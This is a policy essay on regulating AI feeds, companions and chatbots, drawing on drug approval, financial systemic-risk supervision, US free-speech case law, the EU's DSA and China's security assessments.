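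A firm could ask users whether they approve of their use of the product before they start, while they are using it, and again after a few weeks away from it. Approval only during use is a warning sign. Failed attempts to cut down are better evidence, because they show a conflict between what people want and what they do. For adults, a regulator could count as harm only changes that users try and fail to reverse, damage to their health or finances that they did not knowingly accept, and damage to other people. Sleep that an adult knowingly loses over a football match would not count. Children need stronger protection because they are less able to judge long-term effects.

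### Proposals for an FDA for AI

In May 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed an FDA-like system for AI to the US Senate. Several researchers have since worked out what such a system might involve.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell use the term *approval regulation* for a system in which a company needs a government licence that depends at least partly on experiments. They argue that simply copying drug approval would work poorly for the most advanced AI models, because the product is hard to define, many firms may contribute to it, and some of its harms are deeply uncertain and could spread. They think that better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could help with some of these problems.

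These problems are smaller for a video feed, because one firm usually builds and runs it and lost sleep is a familiar harm. The product is still hard to define, for the same reasons that updates are awkward.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, is more favourable to the FDA model. It proposes FDA-style oversight for foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other firms build products on. Developers would have to demonstrate safety, regulators would examine the evidence directly, and checks would continue throughout a model's life. The paper draws heavily on the FDA's regulation of medical devices, which suits software better than its regulation of drugs.

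The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* argues that the FDA's approach transfers best to finished applications, where an assessor can test safety and effectiveness for a particular use, and that foundation models could present intractable difficulties. This seems right for behavioural influence. An AI companion's effects depend on its memory, its notifications and the people who use it, and an assessor cannot see any of these in the underlying model.

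*Certified Safe* (2024), which builds on Carpenter and Ezell's work, recommends that governments seriously consider requiring approval for the most advanced models, but it also lists measures they should pursue first. The FDA's experience with vapes supports that order, because the agency had to judge millions of applications while it was still working out what evidence it wanted.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* opposes FDA-style approval for AI and favours voluntary testing and shared standards. It criticises demands that a model be "proven safe" without a definition of safety, and argues that requiring approval for tools that generate speech looks like unconstitutional censorship in advance. The complaint about definitions is fair, but it applies more to the phrase "proven safe" than to the FDA, which approves drugs for stated uses without requiring them to be free of risk.

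### Standards that AI law could borrow

A law could borrow a standard from these systems without borrowing the approval. The firm would still decide when to launch, but it would have to show that its product met the standard if a regulator challenged it. Five standards could be useful:

- *No worse than a fixed reference.* Drug companies sometimes have to show only that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than a set margin. For a feed, the margin might be five minutes of sleep, and the whole confidence interval would have to lie within it. This would suit routine updates.
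- *No safer way to meet the same need.* EU additive law suggests this one. A firm that wanted infinite scroll for minors would have to explain why a "show more" button would not do. It requires little new research, so a small firm could meet it too.
- *Benefits greater than risks for a stated use.* A firm that advertised its companion as a treatment for loneliness would have to show that it reduced loneliness in the people it was meant for, and by more than a cheap alternative such as a journal.
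- *A margin below known harm.* If good trials showed that children began to lose sleep after a certain number of night-time notifications, the law could set the limit well below that number. For most AI effects, nobody yet has the data to set such a limit.
- *A net benefit to the population.* This is the tobacco standard, and it is the most demanding. The regulator would count people who never use the product, such as the friends of someone who has stopped calling them. It could be justified for a companion aimed at young children, but for a general video feed it would require a judgement about the value of entertainment that no health agency is qualified to make.

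## How finance handles systemic risk

Before 2008, bank supervisors checked that each bank could survive by itself, much as drug regulators judge one product at a time. The financial crisis showed that firms that look safe individually can still fail together. Finance is a useful comparison for AI because Kommerskollegium fears the combined effect of many design decisions that are each lawful.

### Why safe banks fail together

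*Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000) described the problem before the 2008 crisis. *Microprudential* supervision tries to keep each bank from failing, while *macroprudential* supervision tries to limit the damage when much of the financial system gets into trouble. A bank that lends less in a recession protects itself, but if every bank does so, businesses run out of credit and the banks' existing loans get worse. Such crises are "not an act of God or perfect storms", as the economist Borio puts it, because the firms' collective behaviour helps to produce them.

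Kress and Zhang (2024), in *The Macroprudential Myth*, distinguish two ways one firm's trouble can spread to others. One is direct contagion. The insurer AIG had promised to pay other firms if mortgage assets lost value, and by early September 2008 it owed $10 billion to just six of them. The US government rescued AIG because it feared that these firms would fail too, and the rescue eventually exceeded $182 billion. The other is correlation. When Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that month, creditors pulled back from Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, which had similar businesses, although none of the three was among Lehman's 30 largest unsecured creditors.

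Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If their risks are unrelated, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is practically zero. If they all hold the same kind of mortgage and fail only when house prices crash, that chance is 1%. A supervisor who examined each bank separately would find the same 1% risk of failure in both cases.

Links between banks can also help by spreading a small loss across many of them. But *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk* (Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez, 2013) found that spreading risk became harmful in its models once about 2% of shocks came from a distribution prone to extreme losses.

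### Designation and the MetLife case

Since 2011, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, has listed the banks whose failure would do the most damage. Its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) relies on 13 indicators, covering such things as a bank's size, its links to other banks and how easily others could replace it. The Basel Committee (2025) publishes each bank's figures. The 29 banks on the list face stricter rules on capital, supervision and planning for failure, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024).

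The DSA's user threshold is much cruder. A score for AI systems could also count hours per user, how hard it is for users to leave, and how many other products depend on the same model. It would cover a small companion app with very heavy use. But each added factor gives the firm something to dispute, as American regulators discovered with MetLife.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators, designate companies other than banks for stricter supervision. In December 2014 the council voted 9–1 to designate the insurer MetLife, which had submitted more than 21,000 pages of material. MetLife sued, and Judge Collyer cancelled the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016).

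The council had departed from its own guidance without admitting it. In that guidance, it had promised to consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, and to find a threat only if the distress would significantly damage the economy. Instead, it added up what others stood to lose, without subtracting collateral, and assumed both the distress and the damage. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". For example, the council said that the holders of $30.6 billion of MetLife's securities "could sustain losses", but did not estimate those losses or explain how they would destabilise the market.

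The council had also refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The company argued that billions of dollars in compliance costs could weaken it, which would defeat the purpose of designation. The government dropped its appeal in 2018.

A regulator would repeat the council's mistake if it designated a companion app because its 3 million users "could become dependent". It would need at least a rough estimate of how many would. If the app had the same effect as the warmer chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, about 130,000 more users, or one in 23, would show an early sign of dependency. The regulator could then explain how much the app differs from those chatbots, and weigh the expected harm against the cost of the assessment.

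A fixed threshold avoids most of this work. Amazon argued in *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025) that the DSA should have used qualitative criteria to choose which services to regulate. The EU General Court accepted the user-count threshold, partly because case-by-case decisions would have been slower and more expensive. The court would overturn the legislature's choice only if it was "manifestly inappropriate", whereas Collyer was reviewing an agency's decision about one company. A legislature that wants quick designations should therefore write the threshold into the law.

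### Extra capital

Designated banks must hold extra capital, which is funding from a bank's owners, who bear losses before depositors do. The extra amount is a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by how risky they are. In 2025 the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved from the group that holds an extra 1.5% to the group that holds an extra 2% (S&P Global, 2025). For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that move would mean another $5 billion of capital.

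Banks hold capital to absorb losses, but firms that run recommendation feeds have no obvious equivalent, because they cannot store sleep or trust to replace what users lose. They can set aside money for compensation, but this would not restore a teenager's lost school year.

Extra capital requirements also make it more expensive for a bank to create systemic risk, and a law could do the same for AI systems. *Elements for Effective Systemic Risk Assessment Under the DSA* (Broughton Micova and Calef, 2023) mentions a proposal to tax financial transactions that increase systemic risk. The equivalent for a feed might be a charge for every minute that minors spend on it after midnight. Somebody would have to set the rate, and a rich firm might pay the charge rather than change its feed.

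Bank supervisors can set capital requirements because losses and capital are both measured in money. One common measure of a bank's safety is its z-score:

z = (return on assets + capital ÷ assets) / standard deviation of the return on assets

A bank's z-score is the number of standard deviations its return on assets would have to fall below normal to wipe out its capital. If a bank normally earns 1% on its assets, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and has capital worth 7% of its assets, its z-score is 4.

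Nobody can calculate such a score for public debate. Broughton Micova and Calef find no consensus in the EU on what good public debate looks like or when it has failed. They point out that many people once regarded abolitionists and suffragettes as extremists, so a rise in polarisation is not always a sign of harm. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supported their project, as did the French and British media regulators. The companies may welcome the conclusion that harm is hard to define, but it is correct for public debate. Harm to sleep is much easier to define, because researchers can measure sleep in minutes.

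### Stress tests

In a stress test, supervisors invent a severe recession, estimate how much each bank would lose, and check whether it would have enough capital left.

An assessor could test a feed with an invented election crisis, such as a false report on the evening before the vote that polling stations in one city have closed. The assessor would run the report through a copy of the feed with simulated users and record how many see it within six hours, how many later see the correction, and how long the firm's staff take to act. For a chatbot, the assessor would ask thousands of differently worded questions about where to vote. A similar test could use a rumour that a common medicine is contaminated.

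Before the 2024 European elections, the European Commission ran a simpler exercise, working through fictional scenarios with platforms. This kind of exercise can show whether staff know whom to call, but it provides little evidence of what the ranking software would do.

The results would be less reliable than a bank's, because supervisors have decades of data on how unemployment affects loan repayments but hardly any on how a rumour in a feed affects turnout. Simulated users are also a poor guide to how real people respond. The test would be better at comparing two versions of a feed, or at finding a slow response, than at predicting votes.

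Kress and Zhang criticise the banks' tests for examining each bank separately, which overlooks how banks affect one another. A regulator of AI systems should avoid the same weakness. A feed tested alone might pass because it quickly removes a false report, even though people copy the report to a rival service, where a chatbot finds and repeats it. The regulator would need to give every large service the same scenario and use each service's output in the tests of the others.

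### Resolution plans

A resolution plan, or "living will", explains how authorities could wind down a failing bank while keeping essential services such as payments running. The bank prepares much of it in advance, because sorting out thousands of contracts takes longer than a weekend.

For a feed, the equivalent could be a tested switch to a version without personalisation. In the EU, the largest services must already offer users such a version, but a plan would require the firm to be able to move everyone to it within, say, an hour. This would be useful if a retrained feed began to promote self-harm. The firm could rehearse every few months by moving a random 1% of users to the unpersonalised version for a day. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025, and a rehearsal might have shortened that.

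The plain version a firm falls back on can also cause harm. In the experiments during the 2020 US election, people with chronological feeds saw more content from untrustworthy sources. So a firm should test the plain version as well as the switch to it.

Because people can grow attached to an AI companion, its plan would also need to cover notice to users, a way for them to keep their conversations, and human help for those in crisis. Broughton Micova and Calef note that the DSA does not account for the risks that arise when a very large service fails or closes.

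### Protecting the customer

Financial regulators also have rules to protect people who buy financial products. These rules transfer to AI more easily because they do not depend on one firm's failure spreading to others. Under EU product governance rules, a firm that designs an investment must define the customers it is for, consider how it would perform for them in bad conditions, and check later whether it is reaching them.

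The UK's Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023 for products on sale, requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. Firms must also monitor the outcomes customers actually get, including whether some groups do worse than others, and the board must review the results at least once a year. A bank that makes an account easy to open and very hard to close could break the duty even if its terms explain everything.

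A similar duty for a companion app would require the firm to say whom the app is meant to help and keep checking whether it helps them. If users became less lonely on average but recently bereaved users became more isolated, the firm would have to act.

The Consumer Duty fits AI systems less well where customers have no clear goal. Most people agree that a loan should be affordable, but they open a video feed for many reasons, including to waste time. The duty also concerns only a firm's customers, so an AI equivalent would not cover harm to other people or to public debate.

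### Five services that each pass

Suppose a regulator lets a service add up to 20 minutes to a person's daily screen time, compared with a plain version of the service. Five services each add 15 minutes, so they all pass, but someone who uses all five spends an extra 75 minutes a day on screens.

The total matters if harm rises faster than the time lost. Losing 15 minutes of sleep may make little difference the next day, but losing 75 minutes would probably make a noticeable one. None of the five firms would see this in its own data, because each sees only its own 15 minutes.

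Experiments by individual firms could miss most of the effect. Suppose one service switches a user to its plain version, and the user spends 10 of the 15 minutes saved on the other four services. Total screen time falls by only 5 minutes. If all five firms run this experiment, their results add up to 25 minutes, although switching all five services at once would save 75. Experiments can also overstate the effect. If a firm counts only time in its own app, it may report 15 extra minutes that users moved from a rival.

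To measure the combined effect, a regulator could recruit volunteers who let their phones record total use. It would randomly assign some of them to plain versions of all five services, some to a plain version of just one, and the rest to the usual versions. The firms would have to cooperate, since only they can supply the plain versions.

Deciding who must change is harder. If the regulator allowed 45 minutes in total, it could give each of the five services 9 minutes, but that would leave none for a sixth. Limits on the phone itself, such as a shared night-time setting for children, would avoid dividing the allowance between firms, but would give more power to the companies that make phone software.

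Broughton Micova and Calef found that research on finance concentrates on sudden shocks and largely overlooks small ones that accumulate, even though these happen in banking too. They suggest that pollution may be a better model for many small harms online.

### Many apps built on one model

Services can also have a combined effect on people who use only one of them. Suppose 100 advice apps with equal audiences each influence what users think about a proposed tax. The effect of each app varies around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points on a 100-point scale, small enough for a regulator to accept. The standard deviation of the average effect across all users is

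σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where σ is the standard deviation for one app, n is the number of apps, and ρ is the correlation between their biases. If every app has an unrelated bias, ρ is 0 and the result is 0.2 points, because the biases mostly cancel out. If all the apps use one model and have the same bias, ρ is 1 and the result is 2 points, ten times as large. Even a correlation of 0.25 gives about 1 point. An assessor who tested the apps one at a time would get the same results in all three cases.

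This resembles the correlation between Lehman and its rivals more than the contagion from AIG, since the apps need not interact. App makers could report which model they use, so that a regulator can see how many people depend on each model and ask its developer to test for shared biases.

Limits on concentration are another option. Kress and Zhang count limits on how much a bank may lend to any one firm among the few truly macroprudential reforms. An electoral authority could similarly avoid relying on a single model to answer voters' questions. But a second model may be less accurate, and developers who train on similar data may produce models with similar biases. A single model is also quicker to correct once someone notices a fault.

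### Whether the DSA borrows the method or the phrase

In the case about its designation, Amazon argued that online marketplaces could not pose systemic risks because, unlike banks, they do not form an interconnected system. The General Court rejected this argument, holding that the DSA covers risks to society that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, whether or not the services are connected. The law professor Irene Kamara told Courthouse News (2025) that the ruling concerns "who may be harmed".

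In *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, Palumbo reads this as a rejection of the comparison with finance, and welcomes that rejection because platforms and banks pose such different risks. On this reading, connections between services matter only if they make a risk larger.

*Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act* (Stanescu, 2026) defends an earlier paper that compared the Digital Services Act (DSA) with EU financial regulation. It accepts that the DSA does not require contagion, but argues that the DSA still supervises platforms in the way EU law supervises finance. Both single out the largest firms, make them deal with risks before harm occurs, and rely on courts to give legislators wide discretion.

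Stanescu is right that the court rejected only Amazon's version of the comparison. But the three shared features are not unique to finance. EU chemicals law also requires more data from firms that make larger quantities, and it applies before anyone falls ill. After 2008, financial regulators set out to add oversight of risk across firms, and the DSA has little of that. Each service assesses its own risks, and the five services in the example could all comply.

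The DSA provides one place to start, because it requires the board of national regulators, working with the Commission, to publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks. Broughton Micova and Calef argue that the Commission and the board should measure effects on the whole system, because only they can see every firm's assessment. Until they do, the DSA has borrowed the term "systemic risk" and the close supervision of large firms from finance, but not its macroprudential methods, which Kress and Zhang think finance itself has only partly adopted.

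## Freedom of expression and state control

In an election stress test modelled on bank supervision, a regulator would check how quickly a feed limits the spread of a false report that polling stations have closed. A less scrupulous regulator could run the same test with a true report that a minister took bribes, and mark the firm down if the report spread. A law that makes firms assess their influence on beliefs or public debate therefore gives the government a way to pressure firms to limit lawful speech.

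### How firms could suppress speech to lower a risk score

A requirement to reduce risk could lead firms to hide acceptable posts even if the government never ordered a deletion. Suppose a firm must reduce the risk that its feed misinforms people about a vaccine. Of 1,000 posts on the subject, 50 are false. The firm's software catches 90% of the false posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others, so the firm hides 45 false posts and 95 acceptable ones. The firm can truthfully report that the number of false posts in circulation fell from 50 to 5, although about two thirds of the posts it hid were acceptable. If the firm moved posts down the feed instead of removing them, the people who wrote them might never find out.

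A firm risks a large fine if a harmful post spreads, but usually very little if it hides a good one, so its cheapest option may be to avoid a subject altogether. In February 2024 Meta said that Instagram and Threads would stop recommending political posts from accounts that users did not follow, unless users asked for them. It reversed the policy in January 2025. No regulator ordered either change, but they show how easily a firm can reduce or increase the reach of a whole subject.

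Mistakes are also harder to correct here than in food regulation, where wrongly banning a colouring only deprives people of that colouring. If an official wrongly treats criticism of the government as a risk to public debate, the decision may help that government stay in office, and the people who could have exposed the mistake will have lost part of their audience.

### Why a US court blocked California's assessments

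In 2022 California passed a law that imposed duties close to those discussed here. Before offering a service or feature that children were likely to use, a firm had to report on eight possible sources of harm, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content". It then had to make a timed plan to reduce the risks before children used the product. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued.

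In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, kept the assessment duty blocked while the case continued. The court gave two main reasons. First, California was making firms give opinions on a controversial question, even if only in confidential reports, and the First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak. Second, the law turned firms into censors for the state, because a firm cannot reduce children's exposure to harmful content without deciding what is harmful.

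The court discussed a student who researches eating disorders for a school project and then sees more material about them. The firm would have to judge whether the extra material was harmful. The European Commission made a similar judgement about lawful videos in its November findings against TikTok. An American regulator who brought a similar case against TikTok would probably face the same objection.

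The Ninth Circuit applied *strict scrutiny*, under which a law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. California had less restrictive options, which were to encourage voluntary content filters, teach families to use them and enforce existing criminal law. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, goes further than the court, arguing that the whole law harms children and promotes censorship.

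But the court objected mainly to the reports' subject matter. It said that a duty to measure and disclose other kinds of risk "might not create a problem". It also left open whether California could require a narrower assessment of features that "increase, sustain, or extend use", which would include autoplay.

Courts might block even a narrow reporting duty. A second California law, on "addictive feeds", required firms to disclose each year how many minors used their services. A trial court blocked that requirement, and the state did not appeal, according to the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025). Given that outcome, a state cannot assume that courts will let it require firms to report how many users are awake after midnight.

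The assessment duty in the 2022 law remains blocked. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit also kept the law's restrictions on data use and manipulative design on hold, because they were too vague about what they prohibited (*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, 2026). The court lifted the block on much of the rest, which took effect on 3 April, according to *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026).

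Supporters of regulation see these rulings as advice on how to draft future laws. Johnson (2026), who filed a brief on California's side, takes this view in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* suggests that California could delete the vague terms and keep the substance, and notes that newer laws in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina avoid those terms. Clearer wording would solve the vagueness problem, but it would not help an assessment in which firms still had to say which content is harmful.

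### Whether a personalised feed is speech

In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided in July 2024, the US Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms moderate posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, as the Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) explains. The majority also said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards.

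A footnote quoted on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, excludes feeds that "respond solely to how users act online" without regard to independent content standards. Justice Barrett's separate opinion explains why the difference may matter. If people decide to remove posts that support a candidate and write software to find them, the software carries out their editorial judgement, which the First Amendment protects. Software that shows users whatever they seem likely to watch is a harder case.

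California's addictive-feeds law, SB 976, has become the main test of this gap. It bars firms from giving minors feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents. In its 2025 ruling, the Ninth Circuit said that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial instructions, and probably is not expressive if it only gives users what they appear to want. The court let most of the law stand but blocked a rule against showing minors how many "likes" a post had received, because that rule restricted a particular message.

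Meta, Google and TikTok then challenged the law directly. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block it, calling a personalised feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Davila reasoned that a platform makes a value judgement when it bans self-harm content, but when it recommends cat videos it is only predicting that the user will watch them. In September the companies asked the appeals court to intervene (MediaPost, 2026, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*).

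Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects to protecting a platform when it blocks a post but not when it recommends one. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, argues that California's law also violates the rights of teenagers, who lose a way to find what other people have posted. This argument would apply even if the feed expressed nothing.

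Describing a feed as a mirror also doesn't fit what researchers have measured. X's engagement ranking favoured angry posts and moved some users' political views. A feed can have these effects without expressing any message, so Davila's legal conclusion may still be right. But the Ninth Circuit's spectrum gives firms an odd incentive to add a few editorial rules to a feed that mostly maximises viewing time, then claim that the whole feed is protected expression.

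Courts have disagreed about other state laws for minors. One federal judge blocked Virginia's daily time limits in February 2026 (DLA Piper, *Virginia’s social media time‑limit law for minors blocked*, 2026), and another had blocked Colorado's rule that platforms tell minors how social media affects their health (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025). NetChoice sued over a similar warning law in New York on 13 November 2026. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, calls the law an attempt to make websites speak for the state.

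Ohio won an appeal over its restrictions on minors in June 2026, and Florida won one in October. The Florida court noted that the law was as likely to affect Truth Social, Donald Trump's platform, as Instagram (MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026)). A state therefore has a better chance if its rule applies regardless of a platform's politics, but this does not guarantee success, since Virginia's time limits were also politically neutral.

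### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

American courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. In May 2025, in a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output, as *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* reports. The family settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the question.

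OpenAI faces the same dispute. A widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped plan the shooting that killed her husband has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect the company from her suit (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output, which would probably defeat most injury claims.

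In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) defends protecting chatbots on practical grounds, because the government could otherwise decide what answers they may give. This argument is persuasive against rules on how chatbots answer questions about an election. It is weaker against a rule that companion chatbots must remind users to take a break, since that rule applies whatever the conversation is about. Its strength against a ban on affectionate messages would fall somewhere in between.

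### The censorship claim against the DSA

American officials accuse the EU of exporting censorship. In July 2025 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published a report claiming that the Digital Services Act (DSA) makes platforms restrict lawful speech worldwide, because many of them apply one set of rules everywhere. The report cited a fictional scenario from a Commission workshop that treated "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. In the scenario, the phrase appeared beside an image that called a woman in a hijab a terrorist, so the example is weaker evidence than the phrase alone suggests. In December 2025 the US government barred entry to Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the DSA, and to four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

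Some European scholars share part of the concern. A research group led by the Danish lawyer Jacob Mchangama examined comments that had disappeared from Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden in 2023. Depending on the country and platform, between 87.5% and 99.7% were legal. Platforms do remove much lawful speech, but the study cannot show that the DSA was responsible, because firms have their own rules and the Act's main duties were only beginning to apply. The legal scholar Martin Husovec argues that the DSA lets the Commission regulate design and procedure but not create new rules against lawful content, and that the Commission must respect this limit.

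The Commission replies that it regulates how platforms work, while other laws determine what is illegal. The DSA requires firms to consider freedom of expression when they reduce risks, to give reasons when they restrict a user's post, and to offer an appeal. The Commission also says that platforms make more than 99% of moderation decisions under their own terms. But critics complain that firms tighten those terms to please the regulator, and the figure does not show whether they do.

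The text of the DSA partly supports both the view that it regulates design and the view that it regulates speech. Autoplay and night-time notifications are matters of design. But firms must also assess negative effects on "civic discourse". Under one recital, they should consider lawful information that contributes to systemic risks, including disinformation, which they can hardly do without judging what people say.

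Political officials can misuse a duty to assess risk, as Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, showed in August 2024. Before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, Breton published a letter reminding Musk of X's obligations under the EU's Digital Services Act and warning about harmful content. The Commission said it had not approved the letter's timing or wording. X carried the interview anyway, but a smaller firm might have been more cautious. By contrast, the Commission's fine against X for its check marks and other breaches did not penalise anyone's opinions.

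### China's security assessment and algorithm filing

Since November 2018, China has required security assessments for online services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". These are services where people can express opinions publicly or that could move the public to act. The rules name forums, microblogs, group chats, short video and livestreaming, and set no minimum number of users. The procedure has four steps:

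1. *Trigger.* A firm must carry out an assessment before it launches such a service or adds such a function. It must do another if new technology or rapid growth greatly changes the service's influence, if harmful content has spread, or if officials demand one.
2. *Assessment.* The firm examines itself or hires an assessor. It checks that it verifies users' identities, keeps records of what they do and post, blocks banned information, handles complaints, and can give technical and data support to the police and security services.
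3. *Report.* The firm sends the results to the local police and the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. For a new service or function, it does this before launch.
4. *Review.* Officials check the report and can inspect the firm or require it to fix problems.

Since March 2022, firms whose recommender systems have the same capabilities have also had to file their algorithms with the regulator. Within ten working days of starting the service, the firm must submit the type of algorithm, where it is used, a self-assessment and a description for publication. If the filing is complete, the regulator has 30 working days to register it and issue a number. The firm must also report later changes to this information.

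Public chatbots with these capabilities have had to go through both procedures since August 2023. A technical standard for them lists 31 risks and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The firm tests the chatbot on at least 1,000 of these, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. Some of the permitted questions concern China's political system, so a chatbot cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics.

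The same procedure serves both user protection and political control. The 2022 rules forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or overspending, and entitle users to switch off personalised recommendations. They also require firms to promote "mainstream values" in prominent places such as home pages and lists of trending topics. In the chatbot test, a reply fails if it insults an ethnic minority or damages the national image. Records that help investigators find someone who encouraged a suicide can also help them find someone who organised a protest.

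#### The rules for human-like AI

On 27 December 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users, which would cover most AI companions. Providers would have to carry out a security assessment when they launch such a service, when new technology substantially changes it, or when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The monthly-user threshold is about 0.007% of China's population, while the DSA's threshold for very large services is about 10% of the EU's.

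Many of the proposed protections resemble those that European and American campaigners want. Providers could not design their systems to make users dependent or to replace human contact. They would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, get a guardian's consent before giving minors emotional companionship, and have a person take over when a user threatened suicide. But providers would also have to train their systems on data that reflected "core socialist values" and prevent content that endangered national security. To detect dependence, they would have to assess users' emotions, which would create very intimate records that the police can demand.

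The consultation closed on 25 January 2026. The authorities appear to have adopted a final version in April, effective 15 July, and its details may differ from the draft described here.

The Chinese government censored the internet long before 2018 and can also revoke licences and arrest people, so China's example doesn't show that assessments cause censorship. But the assessment procedure itself has no safeguard against political use. In Europe, any protection has to come from courts, elections, the press and the wording of the law.

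### Safeguards against political misuse

#### Duties tied to design and measured outcomes

A law can limit assessments to results that do not depend on what anyone says, such as the number of minors using an app after midnight. A legislature could check each proposed measure by imagining that every political post argued the opposite. If the firm's risk score would change, the measure depends on viewpoint and should not be in the law.

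Limiting assessments to content-neutral measures excludes some real harms. Counting repeated exposure to sensitive themes would help to detect rabbit holes, but somebody must list the themes, and a list that starts with dieting and self-harm could later include protests. Parliament could fix a short list in law so that officials could not extend it. Firms might also meet a neutral target by suppressing speech. If a regulator asked for less anger in a feed, for example, firms could comply most easily by showing less political content.

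An American court can still block a law that focuses on outcomes. Arkansas prohibited designs and algorithms that a platform knew would cause outcomes such as suicide, eating disorders or addiction. A federal judge blocked the law because it covered too much protected speech (Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025)). The dispute was continuing in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026). A duty only to measure late-night use would be much narrower, but no appeals court has yet approved one.

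#### Independent assessors

Assessors who do not answer to a minister would be harder to pressure. The European Commission is a weak model because politicians lead it and it both negotiates trade with the United States and enforces the Digital Services Act against American firms. A separate agency with fixed terms and its own budget would be better, though governments would still appoint its leaders. Private assessors depend on whoever pays them. A foreign government can also punish people outside government who monitor platforms, as the American entry bans show.

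#### Published methods

If a regulator publishes its tests and every request it makes to a firm, journalists can see whether it focuses more on one party's posts, but firms can design their systems to pass the tests. Keeping some tests secret makes sense for night-time use or repetition, but it is dangerous for anything political because nobody could tell whether a secret test used a false rumour or an embarrassing truth. A compromise would allow secret tests only of outcomes named in the law, let a judge see them immediately, and publish them after a year. Firms would still have some time to exploit what they learned from the published tests, and an election could take place before publication.

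#### Judicial review

Courts can block a regulator's demand, as the Ninth Circuit did provisionally in California. They are much less useful when a firm suppresses speech without a formal order. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled against people who said that American officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts, because they could not show that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had probably caused the restrictions. Users in Europe can appeal against the removal of a post, but a general change to the ranking may reduce their readership without giving them a decision to challenge. A law could help by voiding any informal request about lawful content and requiring officials to record all their contacts with platforms, though it would depend on officials keeping honest records.

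These weaknesses matter less for sleep than for politics. If a regulator chooses a poor measure of late-night use, firms waste money and some teenagers get an unnecessary reminder. For political opinions, a legislature could require firms to keep holdout groups and give independent researchers access to the data, without letting any official demand that a firm reduce an effect. The public would learn whether a feed was moving voters to the right or left. But if the feed broke no other law, the state could do nothing more than make sure people knew.
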